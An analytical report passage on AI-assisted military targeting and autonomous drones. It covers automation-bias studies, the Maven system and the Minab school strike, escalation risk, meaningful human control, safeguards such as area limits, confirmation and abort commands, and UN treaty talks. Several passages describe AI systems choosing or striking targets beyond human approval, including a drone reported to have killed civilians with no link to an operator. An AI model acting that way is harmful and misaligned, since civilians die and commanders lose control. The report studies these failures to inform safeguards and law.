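The result for cadets is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain it. But their study can't prove this, because the cadets differed from the public in other ways and took part three years later. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The participants were also answering a survey, without the distraction of radio traffic or the danger of enemy fire.

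Supervising drones differs from this task in two ways that could make automation bias worse. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator usually sees the machine's suggestion first, for example as a box labelled "tank". An operator on the loop also has to avoid errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and the experiment couldn't measure these.

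Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a model is right 99 times in a row, the operator has little reason to study the hundredth picture carefully.

Similarly, in a civilian fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report that people made less effort when an AI gave a confident prediction. Participants still gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. The best policy in the experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the uncertain ones to people.

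An armed drone that sent only uncertain cases to its operator would attack without approval whenever the model was confident. Unlike a wrong fact-check, a wrongful attack can't be corrected. Reviews would also take longer on average, because the operator would see only the uncertain cases. If each review took two minutes, three drones each sending one request every five minutes would overwhelm an operator.

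There is still little direct evidence on soldiers. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. Neither their study nor Horowitz and Kahn's had participants supervise several drones at once. A better test would give trained operators between one and twenty simulated drones, insert known errors and measure how many the operators caught.

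### Air-defence accidents

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn explain that failures in the system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification contributed to both. They describe how an error in an automated aid led to further human and machine failures, while established practice favoured the automated settings.

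Crews were present in both cases, so having a person in the control room wasn't enough. The organisation had also taught its crews to rely on the machine, and telling individual operators to be more sceptical would do little to address that. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), whose case studies include Army and Navy air-defence incidents, therefore recommends changes to training, design and procedures.

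The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* made the opposite error in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues' study of the cadets, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. Telling crews to trust the computer less might have helped in Iraq but would have made the *Vincennes* disaster more likely. Crews need to know when a particular system tends to be wrong, and they need time to use that knowledge.

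### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The 2026 war with Iran is the largest recent example of AI speeding up attacks. The system involved, Maven, advises people and is not a VLA, so its use can show what happens when people have to check many machine-assisted decisions, but not how well a VLA performs.

Maven speeds up sensing and planning. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). He said it also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target, and proposed the direction of attack and the munitions.

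*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven, and that Maven can suggest targets and help rank them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

Before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people and, according to Kahn and colleagues, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. But some of those 2,000 people may have noticed errors while working, so an army that removes them may lose checks that were never part of a written procedure.

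Maven could reportedly process 5,000 targets a day with Claude. Checking each one for ten minutes would take about 830 hours of work a day, or 70 people on twelve-hour shifts. A team of 20 on the same shifts would have less than three minutes per target. The United States actually struck about 340 targets a day, which five people could check at ten minutes each. The Pentagon hasn't published how long its reviewers spent on each target, so it is unclear how thorough they were.

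### The Minab school

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, which also featured in the Vals AI study, took place on 28 February 2026. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The best-supported explanation is that the United States attacked on the basis of old intelligence. Just Security reports that a preliminary American inquiry concluded that US forces were likely responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency had classified the building as a military target because it had belonged to the neighbouring naval base until some time between 2013 and 2016.

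The correct information existed. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 in a digital tool not connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Air Force Times reports that the school also had its own website.

How much AI contributed is still disputed. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled and checked the target list over many years. They say reviewers would normally have rechecked the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images if something seemed wrong. Nobody has established whether they did. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because an internet search could have found the school.

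According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. Both could be true without contradicting Albergotti's sources. People could have entered the wrong classification, Maven could have based its recommendation on it, and another person could have approved that recommendation. In that case, AI would have passed on a human error without causing it.

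The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not published the results by late October. Until it does, there isn't enough evidence to blame AI for the strike or to rule out that AI-assisted speed made the error harder to catch.

Rushing at the last moment seems to have had little military benefit here, since the building had stood there for years. But a slower approval alone might not have saved the school, because a reviewer who sees only the old classification and old pictures can study them for an hour and still approve the strike. Reviewers need information from outside that record, such as a new satellite image.

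AI could help provide it. After the strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Having AI look for reasons against a strike is a sensible use of machine speed. However, the cadets' results suggest that people may ignore a correct warning, so a warning should probably suspend the strike until someone has resolved it.

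### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026, five witnesses spoke to members of Congress about military AI at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

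In Ukraine, AI has shortened some decisions from hours to minutes. Mysyshyn doubted that someone supervising several AI systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it does harm. Mysyshyn added that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

This was testimony rather than measurement, but the workload calculation supports its point about time, and Minab is a plausible example of its point about information. The ability to challenge a system also depends on rank and habit. A junior operator who rejects a recommendation may have to explain why to a commander, while one who approves it usually doesn't.

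If the software records how long each review lasted, which pictures the operator opened and how often the operator refused, armies and investigators can recognise when approval has become a formality. An operator who approves 500 attacks in a row after four seconds each is probably not checking them. A low refusal rate alone doesn't show this, because a very good model would also lead to few refusals. Inserting test cases with known errors would show more clearly whether operators are checking.

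### Could speed start or widen a war?

Two fast systems might react to each other before any leader can intervene. Suppose two countries patrol their border with armed drones that are allowed to return fire without human approval. One drone mistakes a flare for an attack and shoots, a drone on the other side shoots back, and more drones join in. If each reaction takes two seconds and a government needs ten minutes to understand what is happening, 300 reactions could occur before it can give an order.

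A simple model separates the effect of speed from the effect of the rules. Let each side answer an attack of strength x with one of strength k · x. After n reactions, the strength is

xₙ = kⁿ · x₀

If k is 1.2, the tenth reaction is about six times as strong as the first shot. If k is 0.8, it is about a tenth as strong, and the exchange dies out. Whether the fighting grows depends on k, which reflects the drones' instructions and the weapons available. Speed determines how long people have to change those instructions. Ten reactions take 20 seconds if each takes two seconds, but 100 minutes if a person considers each for ten minutes.

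VLAs could make k harder to predict. A programmer can write a fixed limit into conventional software, such as one shot for each shot received. A model that interprets an order like "defend the crossing" may respond differently each time, and its developers can't test it against the enemy's model before a war. A limit in separate software would help if the model can't override it.

The worry also extends to decisions made away from the battlefield. In *Promise or Peril?*, McCauley (2026) expects AI to change how leaders prepare for war and decide whether to enter one. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) calls human control of war at machine speed a more fundamental question than the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the company's models.

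Speed can also reduce the pressure to strike first. A government that expects to intercept most incoming drones can wait after an ambiguous warning, because it can probably still defend itself if the warning is real. Faster analysis can give leaders more time too. If an attack would arrive in 90 minutes and AI cuts the time needed to interpret the warning from an hour to five minutes, leaders have 85 minutes to decide instead of 30.

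This reply is strongest for interceptors and warning systems. It is much weaker for attack drones that could destroy an enemy's air defences within minutes, because the enemy may feel it has to use its weapons before losing them. The same drone can often do both jobs, and an opponent can't easily see which instructions it carries. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has included targeting among AI's advantages and said that the United States must "stay ahead", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). A rival that hears this may decide to speed up its own attacks.

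Neither side of this debate has much direct evidence, because the outcome depends on how two largely secret systems would interact. The risk is easiest to justify for defensive systems that attack only uncrewed weapons and stop once the threat has passed. It is hardest to justify for drones allowed to attack people or cross-border targets without approval, since one misread image could provoke a response from an equally fast system.

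## How can a person control a machine that interprets orders?

Even an operator with plenty of time can lose control of a VLA, because an order in ordinary language leaves out details that the model then fills in. A waypoint autopilot doesn't have to interpret its orders this way, since typed coordinates have only one meaning, even when they are wrong.

Suppose a commander orders a drone to "destroy the blue truck east of the airfield", an order adapted from Scout AI's demonstration. The commander saw one blue truck in a picture taken ten minutes earlier, but when the drone arrives, there are two.

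A conventional program that searches for blue trucks would list both, and its programmer would have decided in advance what it does when it finds two. A strict VLA outputs only the next short movement, which leads towards one truck or the other. If the action head gives the two directions probabilities of 55% and 45%, the difference may come from a trivial detail, such as which truck is nearer the middle of the frame. Once the drone has turned, that truck fills more of each new picture and the other may drop out of view, so the model becomes more likely to keep heading for the same truck. The flight log would show a smooth approach, with no sign that there was a second candidate.

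A designer could make the drone pause whenever the probabilities split like this. But the model assigns probabilities to movements, not targets, so they also split when there are two equally good ways around a tree to the same truck.

Now suppose there is only one blue truck, but it has driven off and parked beside a house. The order still describes the truck correctly. The commander might want to attack anyway, wait, or call the attack off, depending on what the truck carries and who is in the house. The order doesn't specify which, so a model can't infer the commander's choice from the wording alone, however well it understands language.

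### Commander's intent

Armies have the same problem with people, since the situation often changes before a soldier carries out an order. Their remedy is commander's intent, in which the commander states the task, its purpose and the intended result, and subordinates adapt the method. "Destroy the blue truck so that the guns across the river get no shells before dark" is a much better order than the original. A soldier who finds two blue trucks can look for the one with shells. If that truck is parked beside a house and there are three hours until dark, the soldier can wait for it to leave.

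In *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, from Norway's defence research institute (FFI), a developer says that the operator decides what should happen and the drones' software determines how. This works well for flight paths, but choosing which of two trucks to destroy is a decision about what should happen, and it arises only in flight, after the operator has handed over control.

A soldier's training fills many of these gaps. Soldiers learn that "destroy" and "suppress" are different tasks, they know the rules for opening fire, and they have practised with the commander, who has corrected their mistakes. The commander also knows from watching them who can handle a loosely worded order. A VLA has learned to fly from recordings of simple manoeuvres that don't give the reasons for them, so it has not practised changing its flight to suit a purpose. A VLM placed above it could reason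 about the purpose in text, but it might still weigh the house against the shells differently from this commander.

Shared training doesn't always work for people either. At Balaclava in 1854, Lord Raglan ordered the British cavalry to stop the enemy carrying away "the guns", meaning captured guns that he could see from a hill. The cavalry commander, down in the valley, couldn't see them and asked the messenger which guns Raglan meant. The commander was right to ask, but the messenger's answer, a vague wave of the arm, was as ambiguous as the order, and the Light Brigade charged the wrong guns.

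### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control should rule out cases where a person is present but doesn't really govern what happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) turns this idea into two conditions that a system must meet.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On this theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone with a severe phobia of open spaces lacks this control if they see an excellent reason to go outside and help a stranger but can't do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and ask whether the whole process responds to reasons and is those people's own.

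The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. It must register the facts correctly and change its behaviour when those facts give people a reason to want something different. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do in other situations as well as on what it did. For example, it must register children near the target if there are any and must not report them if there are none.

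Good test results can hide a model's reliance on the wrong cue. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake, but by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a VLA might fly to the right truck in fifty tests only because the target was always parked beside the runway.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. That person doesn't have to be watching at the moment of the attack. Drunk drivers are in no state to control a car when they crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

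The same person must understand both the weapon and their own responsibility for its use. An army can fail this test without anyone meaning harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but assume the commander is responsible for its use, and a commander who accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

Control in this sense doesn't make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions and is clearly to blame. The relevant reasons also don't have to be the operator's. If software blocks an attack on a hospital against the operator's wishes, it may be tracking the reasons of the people who wrote the rule.

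### Does a VLA pass?

A VLA could in principle track reasons better than older weapons, because a commander can state a reason in words, such as "not if anyone is near the truck". But it tracks that reason only if the words and the scene change how the drone flies. An army can test this with pairs of scenes that differ in one respect, such as the truck alone and the truck beside a house, or one blue truck and two. It can also keep the scene the same and add the condition to the order. If the drone flies the same way in both versions, it isn't tracking that reason. Current models would probably fail some of these tests, given how weakly they reacted when Wulff and Cangelosi named an object that wasn't there.

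Tracing is difficult because the knowledge is spread over several people. The engineers know how often the model picks the wrong building but have never seen the airfield, and the commander who knows the airfield may not know that a tilted camera can ruin the model's performance. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who cite the list, doubt that commanders can judge all this merely because a procedure requires it.

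With a VLA, the general would also have to know how the model interprets the orders this unit tends to give, and each update could change that interpretation. An officer in each unit could test every new version with the unit's own orders and sign for its use. Designers would have to make such tests practical. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers have a duty to let users check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do.

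### Is the idea too vague?

The usual complaint about meaningful human control is that policymakers and engineers lack a detailed account of what it means, so they can't derive laws or designs from it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Vignard, Horowitz and Scharre, and Roff and Moyes for this complaint.

The two conditions only partly answer this complaint, because someone still has to decide whose reasons count, which reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this, and accept that people who agree on the definition may disagree about a particular weapon. Some scholars, including O'Connell and Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks that following NATO's targeting procedures can be enough, even if nobody is involved in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and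 van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but do not accept that existing procedures guarantee it.

A vague principle can still be applied exactly. Courts have long used "reasonable care", which is also vague. An army could require a given drone to break off at least 99 of 100 approaches in which a person comes within 50 metres of the truck, and then test whether it does. The principle already excludes some arrangements, such as Horowitz and Scharre's example of an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

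This reply is convincing about detecting a lack of control but less so about certifying that control exists, because nobody can list every reason a commander might have for not attacking a truck.

### Area and time limits

The simplest safeguard against the model's misjudgement is a boundary on a map and an expiry time, with software that blocks any attack outside them. The boundary keeps the drone from attacking a blue truck in the next village, and the expiry time keeps an old order from applying to a new situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend such restrictions in general. For example, a driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control in a lane without them.

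Time matters more than it may seem. If a truck can drive at speed v and the drone's information is t seconds old, the truck may be anywhere in a circle of radius v · t. The expected number of other blue trucks in that circle is

N = d · π · (v · t)²

where d is the number of blue trucks per square kilometre. Suppose there is one for every 10 km² and they drive at up to 15 m/s:

| Age of the information | Radius | Other blue trucks expected |
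|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 450 m | 0.06 |
| 2 minutes | 1.8 km | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 9 km | 25 |

The circle is too large because real trucks mostly stay on roads. Even so, the risk of confusion grows much faster than the delay. When the picture is ten minutes old, as in the example, "the blue truck" hardly identifies anything. A small boundary around the truck's last position would exclude most of the wrong trucks, but it would also exclude the right one if it had moved.

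An area limit fails when a protected person enters the area or when the drone's estimate of its own position is wrong. If that estimate could be off by 200 metres, the software should block attacks within 200 metres of the boundary. This reduces a square with 1 km sides to one with 600-metre sides, which is 36% of the original area.

### Permitted target types

A list of permitted target types prevents attacks on whole categories, such as people or cars. It works best for types that civilians don't have, such as missile launchers. It fails when the software mislabels an object or when a permitted type, such as "blue truck", includes civilian vehicles. A strict VLA also needs a separate classifier to apply the list, because it can fly towards an object without labelling it.

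### The Swedish test

A test near Karlskoga, Sweden, in January 2026 combined these limits, including the human-drawn map that Amir mentions. A drone flew over a range, chose a vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. Antipov reports that people had set the mission and its parameters, and that a standby pilot never had to step in.

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout, the company that makes the software, describes how such a drone picks its target. A small object detector looks for missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. The software estimates each vehicle's position, to within one or two metres after several sightings. It then scores the vehicles with a weighted formula and targets the one with the highest score. If a higher-scoring vehicle appears during the flight, the drone can switch to it without asking an operator. If the drone loses sight of its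 target, it flies to the last known position and searches there.

A drone that ranks targets with a formula is controlled differently from a VLA. Suppose the formula multiplies a vehicle's value by the detector's confidence, and the army has set the value of a launcher at 10 and of a radar vehicle at 7. A launcher detected with 60% confidence scores 6 and a radar vehicle detected with 95% confidence scores 6.65, so the drone attacks the radar vehicle. Anyone with access can read and change the two values. If a commander told a VLA to "attack the most valuable vehicle", the corresponding values would be spread over billions of parameters.

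The Swedish design is therefore fairly good for tracing, because a person can understand how it chooses. It is weaker on tracking, because if the detector knows only those three types of vehicle, a mechanic standing beside the launcher doesn't change the score.

The accounts differ on what the drone struck. Antipov identifies it as an armoured engineering vehicle, which isn't one of Scaleout's three types, and names a different aircraft. The accounts may describe different flights, or the vehicle may have stood in for a launcher. If neither is true, the drone attacked something that wasn't on the list.

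### Having the machine restate the order

The remaining safeguards let people correct the machine's interpretation, which is easiest before take-off. *Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026) proposes a system in which an operator selects drones on a map, as in a strategy game, and then tells them what to do. A language model must respond with a list of commands, a short question, or a refusal and a reason from a fixed list. If the operator has selected three drones and mentions "the other one", the model should ask which.

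The operator then sees the commands before the drones receive them. In Krishnan and Ting's example, the operator orders two drones to "scout west until the river", and the software turns this into six flights in steps of 200 metres and two commands to hover near the river. An operator who had a different river in mind can notice this and edit or reject the plan.

Restating an order helps only if the machine adds something the commander can check, such as "the truck at this grid reference, seen at 14:10, and no other". Replying "I will destroy the blue truck east of the airfield" just repeats the ambiguity. A VLA can also describe the right truck and still fly to the wrong one. Krishnan and Ting deliberately don't let a VLA steer. In their proposal, which reports no tests, drones accept only a handful of command types so that an investigator can later find the exact message that caused a movement.

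### Confirmation before an attack

Krishnan and Ting also replace some of the language with pointing. If the order is "follow the red sedan", the drone sends a paused video frame with a box around the car it has found, and the operator accepts or rejects it. If there are two red sedans, the drone draws a box around each and the operator taps one. The same step would settle the question of the two blue trucks.

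In Krishnan and Ting's design, the language model refuses unsafe orders, but it receives only the words, the map and the drones' status, not the video. The detector receives the video but has no rules about what is safe. An order to approach a truck beside a house could therefore pass both stages, leaving the operator as the only one who might notice the house. A close view of the target might not show it, so for an armed drone, the confirmation picture should also show the surroundings.

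Defence companies also promise human confirmation, as Helsing does for Clarity. The drone software company Auterion says that in a live-fire demonstration in Florida, one operator assigned objectives and authorised lethal force against three targets, while software handled navigation and terminal guidance. An overloaded operator might still approve all three strikes without examining them closely.

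A confirmation also goes out of date. It applies to a particular truck in a particular place, so the software should cancel it if the tracker loses the truck or after a set number of seconds.

### Software that overrides the model

Conventional software can check the model's output and block it. In Krishnan and Ting's system, every destination must lie inside the permitted area and outside no-fly zones, at a height of 30 to 120 metres by default. A command that fails a check goes back to the operator as a question. The checks run before commands reach the radio. This suits a planner that issues a few waypoints, but a VLA produces new movements several times a second, so its checks would have to run on the drone.

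The explosive is the most important thing to override on an armed VLA. Many attack drones fly into their targets, so the model that steers also carries out the attack. A separate processor could keep the charge unarmed unless the position, time, target type and approval are all valid. If the model then chose the wrong truck, the drone would hit it without exploding, which could still injure someone but would do far less damage.

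Such software enforces only what engineers can write as a rule. "Not beside a house" might become "no building on the map within 50 metres", which fails if the map is old or if a family is sheltering in a ditch. The software also fails if its information is wrong, and the error is more likely to go unnoticed if the software and the model use the same camera.

### Abort commands

An abort command covers what nobody foresaw, because a person can stop the attack for any reason. Its weakness is time. The distance the drone still covers after the operator sees a problem is

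D = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the time until it starts to brake, and a its deceleration. At 20 m/s, with two seconds for the operator to react, half a second for the link and a deceleration of 5 m/s², D is 50 + 40 = 90 metres. If a child appears during the last four seconds of the approach, the operator can't stop the drone before it reaches the truck. Disarming the charge is faster, because the drone doesn't have to brake first.

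### When the link is lost

Each safeguard depends on the radio link to a different degree:

| Safeguard | What remains without a link |
|---|---|
| Area limit | All of it, if the drone still knows its position |
| Time limit | All of it, since it needs only a clock |
| Permitted target types | The list, but nobody can correct a wrong label |
| Restated order | What the operator agreed to earlier, but no new questions |
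| Confirmation | An earlier approval until it expires, but no new one |
| Overriding software | All of it, if it runs on the drone |
| Abort command | Nothing |

If the link is lost, only the limits people set in advance remain, and people can no longer respond to a surprise. Jamming often disrupts satellite navigation along with the link, so the area limit may fail at the same time unless the drone can find its position with its camera. In the Swedish test, the link stayed up throughout, according to Antipov, so people could have intervened, but Scaleout designed the software to work without a link.

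A Russian attack on 6 July 2026 shows what can happen when a drone has no link to an operator. A small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and three civilians died. Ukrainian investigators believe that soldiers had programmed the approximate destination and that AI then looked for propane tanks to steer at, according to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that the investigators found no antenna in the wreckage. They found an NVIDIA computer, but as with V2U, the hardware can't show what the software did. If their account is right, people had chosen both a place and a type of target, but nobody could call off the attack to spare the people sheltering nearby.

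An army has to decide before take-off what a drone should do if its link fails. It can require a regular signal from the operator and have the drone break off its attack when the signal stops. This preserves human control, but it also lets the enemy stop attacks by jamming the link. If the drone is set to carry on instead, it can attack despite the jamming, but its operator cannot call it off while the link is down.

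The best default for a drone that loses contact with its operator depends on what the operator has already decided. If the operator has confirmed a parked missile launcher in an empty field, continuing for another twenty seconds adds little risk. If the drone is still looking for "the blue truck", it should break off, because the model would otherwise have to choose between two trucks without being able to ask the operator.

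## What rules apply, and who answers for errors?

If a drone destroys the wrong blue truck, the law of war applies as it would if a pilot had made the same mistake. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The existing rules place duties on people and states, so a lawyer investigating the strike has to identify a person or state that breached a duty.

### The duties in every attack

Besides distinction, two rules govern each attack. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attack planners to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm is excessive. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements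 the Geneva Conventions, sets out both rules. Countries that have not joined the treaty accept most of their substance as customary law.

Proportionality is the hardest rule to hand to a VLA, because it weighs expected civilian harm against expected military advantage, and a camera can't measure either. Destroying a truck full of shells may justify some risk to a nearby house if the shells would reach enemy guns that evening, but much less risk if the guns have already withdrawn. A commander can make this judgment before launch, but it holds only for the situation the commander considered. If the truck moves from an empty field to a farmyard, someone has to make the judgment again.

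The duty to cancel an attack is hard to meet when a drone has no link, because nobody can recall it. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a drone may search for half an hour. The commander therefore has to consider before launch what might change during the search, and may have to shorten the search.

### Is a retrained model a new weapon?

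Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state does its own review and doesn't have to publish the result, and no international body checks it. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

The article was written for weapons that stay the same after they leave the factory. A VLA may change every few weeks, and as the drone tests showed, training it on one task can make it worse at another. A 2006 guide to these reviews from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that a state should also review an existing weapon if a modification alters its function. Suppose an update raises the share of civilian vehicles that a model wrongly flags from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200. The drone would endanger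 ten times as many civilian vehicles, but a review limited to function would miss this because the drone's function is the same.

American policy comes closer to covering the problem. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the mission. Its firmest requirement is that senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some human-supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect a base from incoming missiles, are exempt from this review.

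The 2023 version requires a new senior review if a system's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. It also requires further testing after changes. Here is how the two kinds of review would plausibly apply to an armed VLA:

| Change | New Article 36 review? | New senior review in the US? |
|---|---|---|
| Better correction for gusts | Probably not | Probably not |
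| Retraining on new footage, same target types | If it changes the weapon's effects | If the algorithm differs substantially |
| A new type of target | Yes | Yes |
| Same model, moved from desert to towns | Probably, if the first review covered only deserts | Yes |

The second row is the common case and the least clear, because "substantially" has no numerical threshold. The directive is department policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without Congress. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

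Medical regulation offers a workable model for approving updates. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI devices submit a plan that describes future changes and the tests each must pass. An update within the plan then needs no new application. An army's lawyers could similarly approve a range of retraining in advance, provided each version passes a fixed set of tests involving protected people and vehicles. An update that failed the tests or went outside the range would need a full review.

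A commander can't rely on the paperwork alone, because the duty to verify a target applies to every attack. A commander who knows that last week's update hasn't been tested may have to check targets more carefully, use the drone only against isolated targets, or go back to the older version.

### What the UN expert group agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. A Group of Governmental Experts does most of the work. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to agree on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

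The *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), dealt directly with retraining. It said that states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A separate clause said that states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

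The clause on real-time learning would have little effect on current VLAs, whose parameters normally stay fixed during a flight. Engineers retrain them between flights, so the clause that matters is the one on modifications, which the group failed to agree on. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At the following week's meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the missing elements. The United States said the group had needed more time on when and how states should review modifications.

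Austria also complained that a few states had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama objected that the text lacked practical guidance on how to exercise human judgement and control. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

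The group did agree on a description of the weapons it was discussing. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A manufacturer therefore couldn't avoid it by calling an armed drone a reconnaissance aircraft with an optional attack mode.

The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation the attackers have identified themselves, from a class of targets within which the machine picks. A drone ordered to destroy three trucks that the operator has marked is attacking a specific group, but one ordered to destroy any military truck on the road is picking from a class, so it falls under the description.

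Orders in ordinary language can make it unclear whether the commander or the machine selected the target, as with the two blue trucks east of the airfield. The answer depends on whether the drone had a way to identify the particular truck the commander meant, such as a marked image and a recent position.

### The November conference

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. In August, he and the president of the ICRC said that the CCW's review conference in November "offers the clearest path available" towards binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations.

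On 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law is enough. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The CCW decides by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out.

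The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, because the mandate to "elaborate an instrument" commits states to more than further discussion, but a state that opposes a treaty can accept the mandate and still refuse a binding text in 2028.

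No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The 2026 resolution had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions aren't binding and commit a state to less than a treaty would, which explains why many more states vote for them than want to negotiate one.

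### The American and Chinese understanding

The United States and China also discussed military AI when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

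A firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when the White House stated in writing that Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment concerned one rare decision made by a handful of people. The phrase "involved in military decisions" could mean that a person approves each strike, or only that a general chose the area and sent the drones. The second reading would permit nearly every weapon discussed so far. The understanding may still be politically useful, since each government can now ask the other what it meant, but a court couldn't enforce it.

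### Is a new treaty needed?

The ICRC has the most developed proposal, set out in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on their targets and on the area, duration and scale of their use.

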